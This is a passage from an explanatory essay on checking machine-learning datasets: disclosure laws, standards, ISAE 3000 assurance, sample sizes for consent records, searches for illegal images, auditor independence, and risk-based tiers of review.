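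California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosure since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the rough number of data points, the collection period, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law doesn't name an enforcement agency or set its own penalty, so a case would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

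| Rule | Who must comply | Who sees the information | Must an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authorities that ask, and any outside assessor | For some biometric systems and regulated products |
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | The public | No, but the AI Office can investigate |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | The public | No |

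All three rules apply to whoever builds a model or system. A group that only compiles and releases a dataset can fall outside them, as the DataComp team arguably would with CommonPool, although the GDPR may still apply.

### How many have adopted them

| Scheme | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No public count |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Individual companies' announcements, but no official total |
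| Fairly Trained | 9 companies at launch, and at least 16 announced certifications since it began |
| Data & Trust Alliance provenance standard | IBM's account of using parts of it |
| Partnership on AI guidelines | Use by DeepMind |
| Fairwork's AI certificate | No public count |

The ISO Survey, which collects totals from certification bodies, is the closest thing to an official register. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the figures for 16 standards, which don't include ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and 96,709 for the information security standard that Defined.ai is also certified to.

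A figure in a later survey would also need careful interpretation. Mesopartner, a consultancy, notes that some important certification bodies don't take part and that participation changes from year to year. For 2019, the missing bodies included some in Japan, the UK and the US. A rise in the total could therefore reflect more companies getting certificates or more certifiers reporting their numbers. Even a perfect count would cover all organisations that develop or use AI, so it wouldn't show how many dataset creators had a certificate.

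The figure for Fairly Trained comes from datalicenses.pages.dev, an online catalogue that counted the organisation's announcements. The catalogue's compilers think the true number is larger, because Fairly Trained's own undated list looked longer. Partnership on AI describes how DeepMind put the guidelines on data workers into practice, but DeepMind also helped develop the materials, so its experience doesn't show how other companies would respond to them.

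### Comparability and contracts

Standards are still useful because they let buyers compare datasets. Without one, a buyer with five suppliers gets five descriptions that cover different things. With shared fields, the buyer can see if one supplier hasn't explained how it collected its data.

IBM tested the provenance standard on several kinds of data and reported that, over eight months, the average time to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for data from other organisations and 62% for its own. But IBM changed other technology and procedures in the same months, so the standard doesn't explain the whole reduction. IBM also has a commercial reason to report success, because Montgomery, who was its privacy chief, points readers to the company's governance services. Faster clearance benefits IBM, but for people whose data is in the datasets, it matters more whether IBM's staff also rejected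 more bad ones.

Buyers can also write a standard into their contracts. One curator in Zhao and colleagues' study had a vendor that kept workers' pay confidential. The curator could have asked for a contract that required the vendor to answer Partnership on AI's questions on pay and support the answers with records. A small lab might struggle to get such a clause by itself, but it would have a better chance if large customers were already asking for the same thing. Large customers may have reason to ask, because CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About*, an article on work by Partnership on AI and the consultancy BSR, calls existing regulation and company schemes for data workers insufficient.

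### Paywalls, authors and targets

A company can easily afford 159 francs for a standard, but a person who finds her photograph in a "certified" company's dataset has less reason to pay to learn what the certificate required, and she may need several documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to certain European product standards, because they form part of EU law. The ruling helps people get access to official standards under the AI Act, but not to an ISO standard that a company adopts by choice. The requirements of Fairly Trained, Partnership on AI and the OASIS draft are free to read.

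The OASIS draft has a different weakness, in that all the votes for it came from employees of three companies. In the ballot that Bobbitt (2026) opened with *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, six of the committee's eight voting members voted yes, three from Cisco, two from Blue Street Data and one from IBM. These people know how companies handle data, and anyone could comment on the draft afterwards. But a committee like this will naturally think first of what a corporate buyer needs, which may be why the draft has fields for licences and storage locations but not for wages.

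European standards have a wider group of contributors. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that seventeen outside organisations, including trade union, consumer and equality bodies, can comment on the AI committee's drafts. Only the participating countries vote, though.

The complaint that standards judge processes and not results is harder to answer. Standards writers have a good reason to judge processes, because no single error rate would suit both satellite images and chest X-rays. But a company can follow a well-documented process and still release a harmful dataset, and a standard could require some results whatever the dataset is used for. A standard for scraped image collections, for example, could require the creator to compare every image with lists of known child abuse material before release, and to keep a record that an auditor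 could test. LAION made that comparison with its partners' lists in 2024, more than two years after it first released its links to the images.

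## What would count as meaningful assurance

An auditor who tests a creator's record of image comparisons has to decide how many entries to examine, how many failures to tolerate and what to tell the public. Accountants have rules for decisions like these in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard covers examinations of anything except historical financial information, so an auditor could apply it to a dataset.

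### Assurance as accountants define it

Suppose the hypothetical lab gives up scraping and instead photographs 30,000 adult volunteers at night. It wants outsiders to believe its claim that all of them consented. Assurance under ISAE 3000 involves three parties. The lab is the responsible party. The practitioner is an auditor, who must be independent of the lab. The intended users are the people who will rely on the auditor's conclusion, such as a company deciding whether to download the files, or the volunteers themselves. A consultant's private advice to the lab on its consent forms is not assurance under the standard, though it may be useful.

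Before accepting the job, the auditor must make sure that its subject is suitable, such as the consent forms for version 1.0 of the dataset. "The lab's ethics" would be too vague. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. She must expect to get the evidence she needs, and she must put her conclusion in a written report. If the lab can't meet these conditions, or restricts her work so much that she couldn't reach a conclusion, she must normally turn the job down. If the lab asks to narrow the job halfway through, it needs a reasonable justification, and she can't disregard what she has already found.

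Good criteria are the hardest part to supply. The EU required audits of very large online platforms and modelled the method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, audit firms could handle questions about procedures, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks, but there were hardly any criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm developed its own. Brown admits this weakness even though his company sells AI audits and pushed for the EU to use ISAE 3000.

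A prototype rubric in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes acceptable data collection as appropriate, compliant and free of "unethical steps". Assessors might disagree about whether scraping Flickr portraits was unethical. An auditor could more easily check whether every person pictured had signed a consent form, in a language they could read, before the lab released the picture.

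ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion: "The lab held valid consent from the people in version 1.0." She must also examine the lab's internal controls, and can't rely only on what its staff tell her about them. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words her conclusion negatively, a difference many readers would miss: "Nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the lab lacked valid consent."

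At either level, an omission can count as a misstatement. If a datasheet left out that 4,000 photographs showed children, an auditor could call it materially misstated even if every sentence in it was true.

### A test for datasets

An auditor could follow all these rules and still not help the people in a dataset. She might give reasonable assurance only that the age labels are accurate, because that was all the lab hired her to examine. She might also begin her audit after thousands of people had downloaded the files. A test for datasets therefore needs some requirements that accountants' rules do not specify.

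Meaningful assurance depends partly on when review happens. A reviewer should examine the plan before data collection, compare the dataset with the plan just before release, and later check who has the data and how they are using it.

The check also has to cover data subjects, data workers and later uses. An auditor can test the controls on a dataset's use, though she can't promise that nobody will misuse it. For example, she could pick 50 people who downloaded a dataset of photographs and find out whether each had signed the access agreement first.

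People also need a way to complain and have their data removed. An auditor can test this by asking volunteers to submit removal requests and timing the responses. Finally, someone must be able to stop the dataset's release or order its withdrawal. Auditors don't usually have that power, so an ethics board, funder or repository would have to agree in advance to act on a bad report.

Together, these requirements make nine questions:

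1. Is the checker independent of the creator, and is the conclusion meant for people outside the creator's organisation?
2. Is it clear which version of the dataset and which claims the checker examined?
3. Are the criteria specific, suitable and open to the people who will rely on them?
4. Did the checker get enough evidence beyond the creator's own statements?
5. Is there a written conclusion that outsiders can read, with its level of assurance and its exclusions?
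6. Did someone check before collection, at release and afterwards?
7. Did the checks cover data subjects, data workers and foreseeable later uses?
8. Can people complain and get their data removed, and has anyone tested this?
9. Can someone other than the creator stop or withdraw the dataset?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 5 is no, the check isn't really assurance. A check that passes those but fails a later question may still be worth relying on for a narrow claim, such as the accuracy of the labels.

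### Records that an auditor could use

An auditor who arrives when a dataset is released can't watch the lab recruit its volunteers two years earlier, so she needs records from that time. Hutchinson and colleagues propose one record for each of five stages in a dataset's life, and name the roles involved. The last column below lists ways an auditor could use each record.

| Stage | Record | People involved | What an auditor could test |
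|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Why the data is needed, and for which uses | Owner, stakeholders, reviewer | Whether the team consulted the people it lists |
| Design | How the team will meet the requirements, with the trade-offs | Owner, subject expert, reviewer | Whether the team considered existing datasets |
| Implementation | A diary of decisions and surprises | Data creators and labellers | Whether collection followed the plan |
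| Testing | Results of tests, including attempts to find harm | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Whether the tests give the same results again |
| Maintenance | How the team will fix errors and handle challenges | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest data | Whether the team dealt with past complaints |

The implementation diary would probably have been the most useful record at Duke, because someone would have had to write down why the cameras were outdoors. Hutchinson and colleagues compare it to the comments programmers leave in their code, and recommend building it into data collection and labeling tools. Automatic dates also make a diary harder to fabricate just before an audit.

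"Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets" recommends that the team keep "receipts" at the testing stage to show that it obtained consent properly. It also calls for an adversarial tester to look, as an attacker would, for ways the dataset could cause harm, such as privacy leaks or malicious uses. For maintenance, it recommends logging every change, and it argues that a team that cannot maintain a dataset and cannot accept the risks of neglecting it shouldn't create it. Because nobody can recall shared copies, it also advises tight control over sharing wherever people may need to contest the data.

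The reviewers in this scheme can all be the creator's colleagues, so the scheme doesn't provide independence. It also takes time, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to measure the costs and benefits of such documentation. The scheme's main value for assurance is that it would give an outside auditor documentation to examine.

### Repositories as gatekeepers

Many creators release datasets through repositories, websites that store data for others to find and download. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) propose that repositories review each dataset's quality, with at least basic ethical checks, before release and collect users' concerns afterwards. A repository is well placed to do this because it can refuse to host the files and usually has no stake in any one dataset.

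Longjohn and colleagues, who are repository curators themselves, acknowledge several difficulties. Some popular repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their job as providing infrastructure and don't review data. General repositories also host data from so many fields that their staff can't be experts in all of them. These repositories could send datasets to a network of outside specialists, or require a peer-reviewed paper about each one. If one repository refuses a dataset, its creator could still publish it on another or on a personal website.

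The review workload may be more manageable than it looks. *SIEVE* (2025), a proposal for certifying datasets of computer code, cites a study of dataset cards, the documentation pages on Hugging Face. Only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text, but those datasets received 95% of the downloads. A site could therefore check every dataset automatically and save human review for those that contain data about people or reach a set number of downloads. Many people would often have copies before a dataset reached the download threshold, so that trigger couldn't replace a check before release.

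Repositories could also require information that creators tend to leave out. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of vision datasets by Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, in which 36.6% of the papers did not describe the human annotators and only 7.8% reported their demographics. Without that information, a reviewer can hardly assess whether data workers were treated fairly.

Corrections need as much attention as the first review. One repository's documentation for a German credit dataset mixed up or wrongly described the categories of eight variables. A researcher donated a corrected version in 2019, but many researchers have used the faulty one. A repository can put a clear warning on the old version, as the site Papers with Code did on its page for the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset.

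### How many consent records to check

The auditor should start from the photographs, not the file of consent forms, because every form in the file could be perfect while 500 people in the photographs had no form. She lists the 30,000 people pictured, picks 300 at random and asks the lab for each person's consent form.

Suppose all 300 are in order. If 1% of the people had defective or missing forms, the chance of picking 300 people in a row whose forms were in order would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. A higher defect rate would make that result less likely. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the people have defective or missing forms. That could still be 300 of the lab's volunteers, or 10,000 people in a dataset of a million.

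A shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean records. The costs below are based on an auditor who takes ten minutes to check each record and charges $100 an hour.

| Records checked, all clean | Defect rate that remains possible | People affected in a million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $500,000 |

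One defective form among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The cause of the defect may matter more than the higher limit. A missing date could be an isolated slip, but a forged signature would be a reason to check everyone the same recruiter signed up.

Random sampling can miss a problem concentrated in one place. If a small agency recruited 0.5% of the volunteers and forged all their forms, the sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of including none of its recruits. The auditor should therefore also take a separate sample from each recruiter.

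She also has to fix the sample size beforehand. If she keeps adding records until the result looks acceptable, the 95% no longer holds. For repeated checks, *SIEVE* proposes a confidence sequence, whose limits stay valid however often someone looks at the data.

A signed form doesn't prove that the volunteer understood it. To test that, the auditor could phone the 300 people and ask what they thought they had agreed to. If only 100 answered and all of them had understood, the upper limit on the share who had misunderstood would be about 3%, and it would apply only to the kind of people who answer such calls.

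### Rare illegal images need a targeted search

Random sampling works badly for rare and very harmful material. If one image in a million is illegal, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing even one. An auditor would need to sample about three million images for a 95% chance, or more than 17 million at the rate Stanford found in LAION-5B. Finding one illegal image would also leave the others in the dataset.

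The dataset's creator should compare every image with lists of known illegal material. The auditor can check that the comparison covered all the files, and add harmless test images to both the lists and the dataset to see whether the software catches them.

Those lists don't include new material, so the creator also needs software that flags suspicious images. Suppose a collection of a billion images includes 1,000 illegal ones, and the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about a million images, 900 of them illegal. A random sample of 10,000 flagged images would contain about nine illegal ones, compared with an average of 0.01 in a same-sized sample of the whole collection. A child protection organisation would have to confirm that they were illegal. The 100 illegal images the software missed would still be in the dataset.

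Few accountants could run such a search themselves. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may use an external expert but must assess the expert's competence and objectivity. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on external experts for assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a finer scale than limited and reasonable assurance. They designed it for audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

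| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of testing one system, plus the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal records, staff interviews and part of the training data | Problems in anything she did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
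| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to models and training data | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several teams, including checks on hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for such companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

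A dataset auditor should state which kinds of failure her work could have detected. A check of 300 forms that the lab supplied would probably reveal carelessness, but a lab prepared to forge 300 forms could pass it. To detect fraud, she would need evidence that the lab doesn't control, such as calls to volunteers or bank records of payments to data workers.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be accurate about the system examined but misleading about a company's systems as a whole. A company might show an auditor its safest system while riskier ones go unexamined. A data supplier with 300 datasets could likewise offer only its cleanest one. The auditor should choose which datasets to examine, or limit her conclusion to the one she was shown.

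They want an audit's conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. This is easier for a dataset than for a chatbot that changes every week, because the conclusion can include a checksum of the files examined. If the creator adds photographs, the checksum changes and the conclusion no longer applies. For a dataset of links, such as LAION-5B, the checksum would stay the same even if a website replaced the picture behind a link, so an auditor would have to recheck the images.

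The scheme's subject matter applies less well to datasets. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, but its main categories don't include consent from data subjects or fair pay for data workers. Auditors also see no training data at AAL-1, so a company's AAL-1 report would contain very little information about its datasets.

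### Six common checks compared

| Check | Independent of the creator? | Evidence beyond the creator's word? | When? | Power to stop the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board approval | Partly | Rarely, since the board mostly reads a plan | Before collection | Yes, at the institution |
| Exemption letter | Partly, or not at all if the researcher decides | No | Before collection | No |
| Conference review | Yes | Sometimes, if reviewers open the files | After collection | No, only to reject the paper |
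| Datasheet | No | No | Usually at release | No |
| Management-system certificate | Mostly, though the company pays | Yes, but about the company's procedures | At least once a year | No, only to withdraw the certificate |
| Outside inspection | Yes | Yes, from the dataset itself | Usually after release | No |

None of the six passes the whole test. The exemption letter provides the weakest assurance because it covers only the legal question of how much review the rules require. A datasheet has no independent checker either, but it contains claims that someone else could test. None of the six routinely covers data workers' pay.

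An ethics board can refuse a project early on, but it rarely sees the finished dataset. Outside inspectors, such as those who searched LAION-5B and CommonPool, examine the data itself, but usually after people have copied it, and they can't order its withdrawal. Combining the two would come much closer to meaningful assurance than either does alone.

For our lab, the board would approve the plan on condition that an outside auditor checked the dataset before release. If she found no serious problem, she could write something like this:

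> We chose 300 of the 30,000 people in version 1.0 at random and found a valid consent form for each. At 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of the 30,000 lack one. We phoned 100 of the 300 and checked the pay records of all labellers. We did not assess the accuracy of the labels. This conclusion lapses after two years, or sooner if the files change.

The board would read the report before allowing the release. A year later, the auditor would test the access agreements and the handling of removal requests, and the board could then suspend further downloads.

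### Cost and confidentiality

A doctoral student with no budget can't pay for any of this, and a small dataset isn't much cheaper to check than a large one. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% defect rate, an auditor would need to examine about 225 records in a dataset of 500 people, compared with 300 in a dataset of a million. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that there would be gaps across the market if small developers couldn't afford assurance. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so this warning goes against her own interest.

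Checking a dataset's consent forms is a far smaller job than auditing an AI company. At the rates assumed above, checking 300 forms costs $5,000, not $300,000, although planning, phone calls and the report would add to that. Universities could also exchange reviewers, and funders could pay for audits as part of a grant. Exchanging reviewers would save money but make reviews somewhat less independent, since a reviewer may be lenient with a colleague who will review her work next year.

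Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls, so a company worried about its trade secrets could give an auditor access in the same way. The auditor can work at the company's offices or on a monitored computer, and publish a summary while the board of directors gets the full report. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding.

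The more serious secrets in a dataset often belong to the people it describes. A volunteer who gave the lab her address didn't necessarily agree to let an auditor see it. The consent form should mention audits, and the auditor should inspect the records where the lab keeps them and take away only counts.

### When the creator pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for her next job has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required polluting plants to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed four things:

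- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Another agency made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so more honest auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

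The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to recheck than a conversation about consent, but a second auditor could re-examine consent forms and payroll records, or phone the same volunteers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI in the United States, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help fund them through industry fees. Because the fees would be optional, the companies with the most to hide might not join. A clearinghouse for datasets could be compulsory for anyone who wants a grant or a place in a major repository. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, including public disclosure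 of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

### Approval as advertising

A company can use a narrow finding to support a broad claim. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a limited scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. She was writing about a White House accord of September 2026 that calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define independence.

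The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect companies more than people. It mentions a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a creator can hide bad reports and keep trying new auditors. If each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a real defect, and their mistakes are independent, a creator who tries four auditors has a 59% chance of getting at least one clean report. To prevent this, the creator should have to register each audit publicly before it begins and publish the conclusion whatever it is. The exclusions should appear next to the conclusion, and any advertisement that mentions the audit should link to both.

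These rules would make audits less attractive as publicity, so fewer creators would volunteer. That is another reason for funders and repositories to require audits of the riskiest datasets.

### Matching the check to the risk

Most datasets don't need the full test. A sensible scheme would have at least three tiers, and the cheaper tiers would support less certain conclusions.

| Type of dataset | Minimum check | What the check could miss |
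|---|---|---|
| No data about people, such as most satellite images | A datasheet and a repository's basic review, plus pay records if the creator hired data workers | False statements in the datasheet |
| Consenting adults, with little sensitive information | Limited assurance from a reviewer at another institution, with 60 consent records, pay records and a follow-up after a year | Defects in up to 5% of records, and most deliberate fraud |
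| Children, medical records, or identifiable faces on a large scale | Reasonable assurance from an assigned auditor at all three stages, with at least 300 records, calls to participants and targeted searches | Defects in up to 1% of records, illegal images that no list or software recognises, and skilled fraud |

A scraped face dataset would belong in the top tier, but it has no consent forms to sample. The auditor should state plainly that nobody asked the people pictured for consent, and test the protections the creator offers instead, such as blurred faces and restricted access. The ethics board, or another body with the power to refuse, should decide whether those protections are an acceptable substitute.

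A dataset's creator shouldn't choose its tier, because almost anyone can describe their own dataset as low risk. A funder, board or repository could assign the tier based on whether the data shows people, whether a stranger could identify them, whether any are children, and who will be able to download the files. If any of these changed, for example if someone added names or opened a restricted dataset to the public, the dataset would need a new check.
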